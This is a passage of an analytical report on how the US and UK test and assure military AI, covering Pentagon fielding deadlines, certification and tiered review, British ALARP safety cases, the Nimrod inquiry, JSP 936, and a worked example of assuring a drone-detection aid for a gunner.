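As a rough estimate, if eight vendors each release four models a year and each model serves ten uses that affect safety, evaluators face 320 combinations of model and use. If each combination takes three people two weeks, the work comes to 1,920 person-weeks, or about 42 people working full time for a year. The whole operational test office now has 46 people. The task isn't necessarily impossible, because the armed services and the AI office do much of the testing and automation would cut the total, but a staff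 of roughly that size would need funding.

Thirty days also limits what testers can establish about rare failures. If they judge 100 outputs a day for 30 days and find no failures, the rule of three from the first section gives an upper limit of 0.1% for the failure rate. At the Iran campaign's opening pace of 1,000 targets a day, a rate of 0.1% would still mean one failure a day. More staff could judge more outputs, but they would also need test cases that resemble the next war.

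Test results for one use are also weak evidence of how a model will perform in another. Kane and Chaudhry cite a 2025 benchmark in which models invented answers to between 27% and 85% of short factual questions. Current models are much better, so the figures are a poor guide to the models the military uses today. The variation still matters, because a general language model may summarise a document well but misread a list of map references.

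They add that operators who are rushed into using a model before they know how it fails may learn to distrust it and stop using it, as the pilot in DARPA's test did when he switched off his AI assistant. The Pentagon would then meet its deadline but gain nothing from the new model.

### Certification, tiers and retesting

Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to require certification before the Pentagon awards a contract. The company would have to show that its system is robust, that people can oversee it and that its outputs can be explained. It would also supply a "model card", a standard document listing the system's training data and the gaps in that data, the conditions in which it was tested, its known failures and the uses for which it is not certified. A card for the early Maven would have listed images of the Middle East as training data.

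The government has more bargaining power before it awards a contract, because a company then has more reason to reveal weaknesses. But a certificate covers only one version of a model, so it will soon be out of date if the vendor replaces the model every few months. The contract would need to require a new certificate with each update, and someone in government would need to check it.

The group also wants a law that gives a person at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous lethal attack, with exceptions for urgent defence. It argues this partly on the grounds that the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had less than ten seconds. The British inquiry put the time at about a minute, and the crew still fired. They needed a working radio link and a picture of the air traffic around them more than extra time. A legal minimum would prevent the worst kind of supervision, in which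 a person has almost no time to decide, but it would do little for reviewers who lack the facts.

Courtney proposes three tiers instead, so that the effort depends on the consequences of an error:

- Low-risk office software, such as chatbots and document summaries, would go through automated checks within 72 hours.
- Mission support, such as logistics and aids for intelligence analysts, would get a 15-day review that builds on another service's approval.
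- Safety-critical AI, including targeting and autonomous weapons, would need a full assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by test evidence, that a system is trustworthy enough for a stated range of uses.

The first two tiers fit within the 30-day target. The third has no time limit, and many systems in it would miss the target. That seems right. The Pentagon could therefore keep the target for most uses if it openly exempted the dangerous ones.

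The boundaries between the tiers are the weak point. Claude's work on intelligence reports in Maven could count as document summaries in the first tier, as an analyst's aid in the second or as targeting in the third. A programme in a hurry would choose the lowest tier it could defend. The tier should depend on how the output is used, so any summary that helps decide where a missile goes belongs in the third tier, even if the same model does routine writing elsewhere.

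Courtney also worries that the joint board running the tiers could become slow, or that the services would resist it. He suggests returning the board's powers to the services if it misses its own deadlines in its first 18 months. This would put useful pressure on the board, but a service that disliked it could also regain powers by helping it to fail.

Software changes after approval, which is a problem for both certificates and tiers, and continuous testing deals with it. The directive already requires monitoring to identify when a changed weapon needs more tests. Courtney would add automatic performance monitoring, quarterly joint reviews of the pace-setting projects and a yearly update of every assurance case. He notes that the January strategy's monthly reports cover new capabilities but not older ones whose performance may be slipping.

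Quarterly reviews are too slow for a 30-day cycle, because a model could be fielded and replaced between reviews. It would be better for each update to trigger a review. Each new model could first run a fixed set of old cases, including errors operators have reported, to catch negative flips (new errors on old cases). Vendors should never see these cases, since a model trained on them will pass the test. For targeting, the new model could then run alongside the old one for a few weeks while analysts examine cases where the two disagree.

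Tests of this kind take little effort to run once they have been built, and they are the only one of the three proposals that becomes more useful as updates speed up. They cannot find failures in situations nobody thought to include, so a new theatre or opponent would still require new trials with the people who will use the system. They also work only if staff can go back to the old model when the new one fails. Pentagon contracts should therefore require vendors to keep the previous version available, as well as deliver the latest one within 30 days.

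## The United Kingdom's rules: arguing that a learned system is safe enough

While the American AI strategy gives officials a target date for fielding new models, British rules require the people responsible for a system to make a safety case, an argument backed by evidence that they have reduced the risk to life as far as they reasonably can. Since 2024, a Ministry of Defence directive has added requirements for systems that contain AI.

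A safety case suits learned components fairly well because it can combine several kinds of evidence even without a complete specification. Its value depends on how good the argument is and on whether anybody has seriously tried to prove it wrong. A completed safety case did not prevent the deaths of 14 people aboard a British aircraft in 2006.

### As low as reasonably practicable

The Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems*, usually called Defence Standard 00-056, explains that the ministry must reduce every identified risk to life until it is both tolerable and "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The current edition is Issue 8, from October 2023.

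The ministry must reduce an intolerable risk whatever the cost. If a risk is small enough to be broadly acceptable, following current codes and good practice is sufficient. For risks in between, those responsible follow good practice and then add safeguards until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit.

Suppose fitting a second camera to every gun in a fleet would cost £5 million and prevent an expected two deaths. If officials value preventing a death at £2 million, the benefit is £4 million, and the cameras would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test. Under ALARP, officials would probably still have to buy them, because £5 million is not grossly disproportionate to £4 million. They could probably refuse if the cameras cost £40 million.

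Learned components make this calculation less certain. If the estimate of two deaths prevented could as easily be 0.5 or 4, the benefit could be anywhere from £1 million to £8 million. Officials could then argue for or against the same camera by choosing the estimate that suits them.

A contractor can write the safety case, but only an "accountable person" can judge that a risk is tolerable and ALARP.

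The standard defines a safety case as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. Contractors must supply diverse evidence, so that one mistaken piece of evidence does not invalidate the whole argument. Their engineering work must also be able to reveal counter-evidence, meaning signs that the system might not meet its safety requirements. When an autonomous system does something unexpected, someone has to work out whether this is an acceptable part of the design or counter-evidence.

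The standard acknowledges that engineers may be unable to trace a requirement to the part of a learned component that fulfils it. When they can't, contractors have to offer another argument that the component meets the requirement's intent.

It also ranks safeguards. Contractors should first try to eliminate a hazard, then substitute something less dangerous, then add engineering controls. Administrative controls, which include human factors, come fourth. A contractor who relies on an operator to catch the software's mistakes should therefore explain why no stronger safeguard was practicable. This ranking is a useful corrective to the American software index, which rates software more favourably when people review its output.

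### The Nimrod's safety case

On 2 September 2006 the RAF reconnaissance aircraft Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air. Leaking fuel had ignited on a hot pipe, in a part of the fuselage that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic fire suppression. The aircraft exploded, killing everyone aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, led the independent inquiry and reported its findings in *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

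*Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) describes how the ministry outsourced the Nimrod's safety case to the aircraft's original manufacturers, who took four years and charged several hundred thousand pounds. None of the people who flew or maintained Nimrods at their home base had helped write it, and very few knew it existed. Officials signed it off during a PowerPoint session, although 40% of the risks, including the one that destroyed XV230, had not been properly closed or mitigated.

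According to the Haddon-Cave Review, quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, the people involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Writing the safety case became "a paperwork and 'tick-box' exercise". The Review concluded that a careful safety case would have found the fire risk and prevented the loss.

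Thirty years of flying misled people about the aircraft's safety, and no learned component has that much operating history. The design had always allowed fuel to reach the hot pipes, people had not treated earlier leaks as a warning, and by 2006 the RAF was flying ageing aircraft harder than before.

Haddon-Cave found similar faults in military safety cases generally. They were long and obscure, and they gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. They were written to show that equipment was safe, when they should have been used to look for ways it might be unsafe. Auditors checked the process but not the substance. Witnesses had made many of the same complaints several years earlier at Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash.

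Haddon-Cave nevertheless wanted to keep safety cases, which he called invaluable when used properly. He recommended renaming them "risk cases", keeping them short, writing them inside the armed forces and giving operators and maintainers a major role. In December 2009 the government accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations. *Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) welcomed the government's plans for an independent military airworthiness authority, a new approach to safety cases and a new structure of "duty holders", named people responsible for operating equipment safely. The ministry later set up the Defence Safety Authority, which regulates safety and investigates accidents across all the armed forces.

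In some areas, the reforms did not go as far as Haddon-Cave wanted. The 2023 standard still uses the term "safety case", and contractors are still expected to write many of them. Military aviation is closer to his recommendation, because contractors there supply assessments that support a single safety case for each aircraft type. The requirement to look for counter-evidence also addresses one of his main criticisms, if contractors take it seriously.

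### What JSP 936 adds

The Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), usually called JSP 936, applies to all defence projects that include AI, from target recognition to personnel software, except low-risk office tools. It does not replace existing safety rules.

Each major organisation in the ministry must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer and report every year on the ethics of its AI. A project's risk determines who must approve it. The riskiest projects go to one of the ministry's top civil servants or, in exceptional cases, to ministers.

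That rating has the same weakness as the American software index. It is based on residual risk, the risk that remains if all the controls are "working as intended". A project can therefore avoid senior scrutiny by assuming that the people who check the software will catch its mistakes.

JSP 936 is stronger on human factors than the American AI strategy. Projects must analyse which tasks go to people and which to the AI, and involve users in testing, including after the AI is retrained. Crew training should cover difficult cases that force a return to older ways of working. If the AI advises an operator, the project should identify the operator's other sources of information to judge how much influence the advice is likely to have.

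A project needs separate data for training the model, for the developers' own tests and for checks by an independent team. It must show that the AI behaves safely when inputs fall outside its operating envelope. After each update, the tests must cover old behaviour as well as new, which should reveal at least some negative flips (inputs the model handled correctly before the update but not after).

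Once a system is in service, its users must monitor its performance and check whether conditions are still within the envelope. If it behaves outside acceptable bounds, they must take it out of use until someone at the right level has reviewed it. But JSP 936 says only that monitoring should happen at "an appropriate rate", so each project has to decide what that means.

When AI replaces a person or an older system, its developers may be able to argue that the new risk is no greater than the old one. That comparison is useful but does not satisfy the ALARP test, because a new aid that is only as safe as the old method may still need another safeguard if one is available at reasonable cost. The directive also tells projects not to adopt AI that they cannot assure well enough.

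The ministry calls the directive an "aiming point" in its cover note because many of the supporting tools were unfinished. It planned to develop a second part with detailed guidance during 2024. According to *Supporting Resources*, a web page for defence AI teams, Part 2 exists as a toolkit for assessing ethical risk but is not publicly available. The ministry promised to review JSP 936 at least every two years, so a review was due by November 2026. The November 2024 edition of Part 1 still appears to be the latest public one.

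The Defence AI Centre, which gives projects technical guidance, has since published a handbook for people who build and use these systems. The law firm Burges Salmon says the handbook covers a system's whole life and presents risk as something to manage continuously.

### A drone-detection aid for a gunner

An invented example shows how these rules fit together. Gunners have always searched the sky by eye. Now a camera on the machine-gun mount feeds a learned detector, which sounds an alert and draws a box around anything it classifies as a hostile drone. The gunner still identifies the object, decides whether to shoot, aims and fires. The software cannot move or fire the gun.

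The two main hazards are that a hostile drone gets through and that the gunner shoots at a friendly drone because the aid has marked it. For the first hazard, suppose that gunners stop 60% of drones when they search by eye and 90% when they get a timely alert. A gunner who has come to rely on the aid no longer searches properly, and stops only 10% of the drones that the aid misses. The share of drones stopped is then

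share stopped = d × 90% + (1 − d) × s

where d is the share of drones for which the aid gives a timely alert and s is the share of the others that the gunner stops.

| | Aid alerts to 95% of drones | Aid alerts to 50% of drones |
|---|---|---|
| No aid | 60% | 60% |
| With the aid, gunner keeps searching | 88.5% | 75% |
| With the aid, gunner stops searching | 86% | 50% |

When the aid works well, a gunner who stops searching does almost as well as one who keeps searching, so the crew's commander would hardly notice that the gunner had stopped. If bad light then halves the aid's performance, the gunner who stopped searching does worse than one who never had the aid. The safety case therefore has to cover the gunner's habits and the operating envelope as well as the detector's accuracy.

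### Building the argument for the learned part

For the detector itself, a project could follow AMLAS, a method from the University of York. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages.

The first is scoping, in which engineers work out what the whole system needs from the learned component. They have to take account of how people will use its output, including automation bias. Our gunner needs 12 seconds to find, identify and hit a drone, and has to hit it at least 100 metres away. If drones fly at up to 40 metres per second, the alert has to sound when the drone is at least

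100 + 40 × 12 = 580 metres away.

In the second stage, engineers turn that need into testable requirements. A performance requirement might be that the aid alerts the gunner to at least 95% of drones before they come within 600 metres, with no more than two false alerts an hour. A robustness requirement might be that it does so against sky, trees and buildings, and with some dirt on the lens.

The third stage is data management. The data must be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced, the same four properties that JSP 936 uses. Hawkins and colleagues describe a model for detecting kidney failure that was trained on data from patients who were 93.6% male, so its reported accuracy might not have held for women. Training the detector mostly on images of drones against a clear sky would be an equivalent mistake. The project also needs plenty of images of birds and friendly drones, taken with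 the same kind of camera.

In the fourth stage, the developers train the detector and test it themselves. In the fifth, an independent team verifies it with data the developers have not used. To show with 95% confidence that the detector misses fewer than 5% of drones, the team needs about 60 independent drone flights without a miss, by the rule of three. With 200 flights, it can show the same thing with up to four misses.

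The team should apply this test to each condition separately. If only 20 of the 200 flights were against trees and all four misses happened there, the aid would pass overall despite missing a fifth of the drones seen against trees. Testing six combinations of light and background would take about 360 flights without a miss. Mathematical proofs can replace some tests, but Hawkins and colleagues warn that a proof that tiny changes in pixel values don't affect an image classifier is weak evidence of how it will perform in rain.

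The sixth stage is deployment. Engineers connect the detector to the real camera and alarm, test the whole system in realistic scenarios, and monitor whether their assumptions still hold. They must repeat this stage for every update.

The complete safety case might then look like this:

| Claim | Main evidence | Counter-evidence to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Overall: the risks from drones and from mistaken fire are tolerable and ALARP | The claims below, and a costed list of the safeguards the project rejected | Crews do worse with the aid than without it in any permitted condition |
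| Operating envelope: daylight, no rain or fog, drones up to 40 metres per second | Trials at the edges of these conditions, and sensors for light and rain | Crews use the aid at dusk, or meet faster drones |
| Data: the images cover the whole envelope | Counts of images for each condition, and a second check of the labels | A background or type of drone that is missing |
| Model: at least 95% of drones marked by 600 metres, with at most two false alerts an hour | Independent flights in each condition | Misses that cluster in one condition |
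| Operator: gunners keep searching and reject wrong boxes | Trials with planted errors, repeated after crews have used the aid for several weeks | Gunners catch fewer errors as they gain experience |

The ranking of safeguards matters for the second hazard. If the project relied on gunners alone to recognise friendly drones, it would have to explain why the software could not use those drones' reported positions to suppress the box. If adding this took little money or effort, leaving it out would probably fail the ALARP test.

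AMLAS covers only the learned component and focuses on models trained on labelled examples before deployment. It would only partly fit the X-62A's agents, which learned by trial and error. Their safety case could rely more on run-time assurance.

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies AMLAS to a learned component that detects pedestrians for a car's emergency braking. This shows engineers can carry out the whole process, but not that the process prevents accidents.

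AMLAS produces 34 pieces of evidence for one component, and a whole weapon system might contain several such components. It sets out its arguments in Goal Structuring Notation, a type of diagram that links claims to evidence. Haddon-Cave has seen such diagrams that were yards long and warned that readers find false comfort in complexity. The gunner's commander needs something closer to the table above, although an auditor may need all 34 items.

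### A missed handover and a late alert

The operator row of the table needs more analysis than AMLAS provides. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) describes a five-step method that engineers can use to find out how people and AI might fail together before they build anything.

First, the analysts draw the activities of the person and the machine in parallel lanes. Each lane is a loop of observing, making sense of the situation, deciding and acting. In our example, the aid receives images, classifies objects, decides whether to alert and sounds the alarm. The gunner hears the alarm, looks, identifies the object, decides and fires.

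Second, they mark every point where something passes between the lanes. The aid sends the gunner alerts, and also warns the gunner when it is too dark for the aid to work. The gunner tells the aid which part of the sky to search and can switch it off.

Third, they ask a standard set of questions about each of these points. Some cover whether the person might use the output as the designer intended, misuse it, abuse it or ignore it. Others cover the machine's accuracy, bias, variability, stability, handling of uncertainty and robustness. Fourth, they restate each general failure as one specific to this system. Fifth, they trace that failure's causes backwards and its effects forwards through the diagram.

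Suppose the light falls below the permitted level at dusk. The aid stops giving alerts and shows a small "manual search" message, which the gunner does not see because he is looking at the sky. He takes the silence to mean that there are no drones. Tracing the failure forwards, we find that nobody is searching properly. The gunner would stop only 10% of the drones, which is worse than the bottom right-hand cell of the earlier table because the aid is no longer finding any.

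It can be traced to a designer who used a quiet visual message to transfer responsibility for the search. The McCain's consoles had a similar fault. A better design would sound a distinctive tone until the gunner pressed a button to accept the search, and would warn the vehicle's commander if he did not press it within five seconds.

For the late alert, suppose a flock of birds fills the picture and the software takes two seconds longer to process it. A drone flying at 40 metres per second travels another 80 metres in that time. The alert sounds at 520 metres instead of 600, leaving the gunner 10.5 seconds for a task that takes 12.

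If an alert comes late, the drone may get through. The gunner may also skip identification to save time and shoot at a friendly drone. If alerts are often late, he may start to ignore them. Tracing the late alert back to its cause suggests that nobody tested the processor with a crowded picture.

Engineers could make the software process fast-approaching objects first. They could also make it alert the gunner whenever it falls behind, but each alert is another handover that he might miss. Analysts who examined the two failures separately could easily overlook this risk.

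The standard questions about the machine do not directly cover whether its output arrives in time. Larwood and colleagues' own example, an AI that helps to schedule landings, does include the case of advice that a controller cannot understand quickly enough, and they suggest that others add a set of questions about timing. They illustrate the method only with this example, set at an invented airport, and do not compare the failures that analysts find with and without the method. The method is a sensible way to organise a discussion between engineers and gunners, but a completed diagram is not evidence that the list of failures is complete.

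### Introducing the aid in stages

Even a good safety case contains predictions about how crews will behave, and the safest way to check them is to let crews depend on the aid gradually. Hawkins and colleagues suggest running a new system in the real environment while a stable one still does the job. They give the example of a hospital that trials an eye-disease model for six months while clinicians make every diagnosis. The criteria below are invented, and a project should set its own before the first stage begins.

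| Stage | What the crew does | Advance when | Go back when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent running | Searches by eye while the aid records its detections and shows nothing | The aid meets its targets in every permitted condition | The aid misses a whole type of drone, in which case it returns to its developers |
| Advice only | Sees the alerts but keeps its full lookout | Crews stop more drones than before and reject at least 95 of 100 wrong boxes | Crews search less, or fire at a marked friendly drone in a trial |
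| Limited use | One unit relies on the aid in daylight and stands down a lookout | The aid passes its weekly checks for six months | The aid fails a weekly check, or a gunner misses a handover |
| Wider use | More units use it, then the project adds new conditions one at a time | Each new condition passes its own trials | The aid fails a check, or the unit meets a new type of drone |

Silent running is an inexpensive way to compare the aid with existing practice, but it cannot show how the aid changes a gunner's behaviour. Those changes first become visible in the advice-only stage, which should therefore last long enough for the novelty to wear off.

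For the weekly check, a unit could fly 20 practice drones and go back a stage if the aid missed four or more. An aid that still missed only 5% of drones would fail the check by bad luck in 1.6% of weeks, or about once in 14 months. If it had deteriorated and missed 20%, it would have a 59% chance of failing in any given week and an 83% chance of failing at least once in two weeks. By our earlier formula, a gunner who no longer searches does worse than one without an aid if the aid gives timely alerts to fewer than 62.5% of drones. A single weekly check would catch a fall to that level 97% of the time. A project could use such calculations to decide what "an appropriate rate" of monitoring is.

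Units under attack may reasonably object that delaying the aid for months of trials will lead to deaths. The formula partly supports this objection. If a gunner keeps searching as well as before, the share of drones stopped is 60% + 30% × d, which cannot fall below 60% however bad the aid is. In an emergency, a force could therefore shorten silent running and go quickly to advice only, as long as crews actually kept their full lookout. False alerts could still distract them or lead to mistaken fire, so the project would have to test for those first. Rushing the next stage, when the lookout stands down, would be harder to justify.

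A retrained detector should start again with silent running, though that might take only days if the unit has practice drones and old recordings.

### How well the British approach works for AI

Most of the published evidence is about whether the Ministry of Defence can carry out its own rules. The ministry's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) reports on the work of the Responsible AI Senior Officers. It shows that the ministry has put part of the structure in place, but it is the ministry's own account, and appointing officers is an early step.

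Cockburn and Farrow (2026) are more critical in *AI Assurance in UK Defence*. Cockburn also co-wrote the five-step failure analysis. The two reviewed the requirements of JSP 936 and found eight areas of difficulty, including what counts as adequate evidence and how people and AI interact. They consider JSP 936 a sound basis for governance but think the ministry needs better methods, guidance and organisational capability before it can apply the directive effectively. They analysed the directive's text, so they identify likely problems but do not measure how often projects run into them.

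A system that tested well can fail six months into service because the enemy adapts or conditions change, so JSP 936 requires monitoring. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* finds that contracts do not yet put this requirement into concrete terms. A supplier whose contract does not mention monitoring has little reason to provide the data or to fix problems that monitoring reveals.

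The supply of people who can check AI is another constraint. The Alan Turing Institute interviewed people working on AI assurance in defence, national security and policing, and found that both the supply of assurance services and the demand for them were limited. If independent assessors are scarce, project teams may be tempted to let suppliers write the safety case and then check only that it exists, as the ministry did with the Nimrod.

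According to the consultancy Guidehouse, the House of Commons Defence Committee noted in early 2025 that the ministry had missed several targets in its digital strategy, and concluded that cultural change would take longer than planned. The committee was assessing digital reform as a whole, not the safety of any AI system, but its findings make it less likely that the ministry will soon meet all the requirements of JSP 936.

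None of these studies compares accidents or near misses in projects that did and did not follow the British approach. Such a comparison may take years, because serious accidents are rare. The ministry could get useful evidence sooner by asking an independent team to look for missed hazards in several finished safety cases, then checking how many of those hazards later appeared in trials or service. If independent teams regularly found serious hazards, the ministry would know that its safety cases were becoming a paperwork exercise again.
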